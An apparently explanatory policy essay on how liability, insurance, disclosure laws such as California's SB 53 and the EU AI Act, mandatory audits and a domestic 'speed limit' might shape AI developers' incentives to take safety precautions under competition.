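Competing AI developers have been compared to the owners of five asbestos mines where the same worker was exposed, when exposure at any two would have caused the worker's disease. Each owner could say that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would hold every owner liable anyway. If courts treated AI developers the same way, developers could not defend themselves by pointing out that a rival was doing the same thing. But a company cannot lose more in a lawsuit than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits does less to prevent the largest disasters.

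Insurance could reward care earlier, because an insurer that can inspect a developer's precautions can charge careless developers more. But neither California's nor the European Union's main law on frontier AI requires developers to buy such insurance.

Those laws focus on disclosure and risk management. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including for breaking their own framework. In mid-2026, Anthropic earned about $1 million in revenue every eleven minutes, so the fine alone would hardly affect a decision about when to release a model.

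Enforcing a company's own promises may also give it a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate compliance framework, so California probably can't fine it for missing a goal in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The European Union can impose larger penalties. Its AI Act allows it to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, which is only about a day's revenue at the mid-2026 rate. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice seems to let companies compare their models with openly available ones when deciding how well to guard against theft. It is less clear whether they may do so for other safety measures.

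Disclosure may matter more than the fines, because developers are more likely to hold back if they can see their rivals doing the same. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will add to these duties. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, but it had not been enacted when AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) recorded it in July.

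Mandatory audits would change developers' incentives if failing one delayed a developer by more time than it had saved by skipping safety work. Suppose skipping the work saves four weeks, but the developer loses twelve if an auditor finds out and blocks the release. Skipping it then saves time on average only if the chance of discovery is below one-third. Audits would have a weaker effect if auditors could not block a release.

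SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, and Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Amodei wants the law to require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. Regulators could then block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model.

Even with audits, developers still gain by being the first to pass. A common speed limit would reduce that gain directly, because no developer could benefit from moving faster than the limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes such a policy as controlling when developers in one country or worldwide build AI above a given capability level. It suggests that the United States might begin with domestic rules instead of waiting for an international agreement.

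Foreign competition limits how much one country can slow AI development alone. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept to their current pace, a domestic limit that delayed American companies by three months would leave them ahead, but a one-year delay might not. However, followers learn from the leaders' published methods and models, so slowing American companies might slow Chinese developers too. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act limits how fast companies can develop AI.
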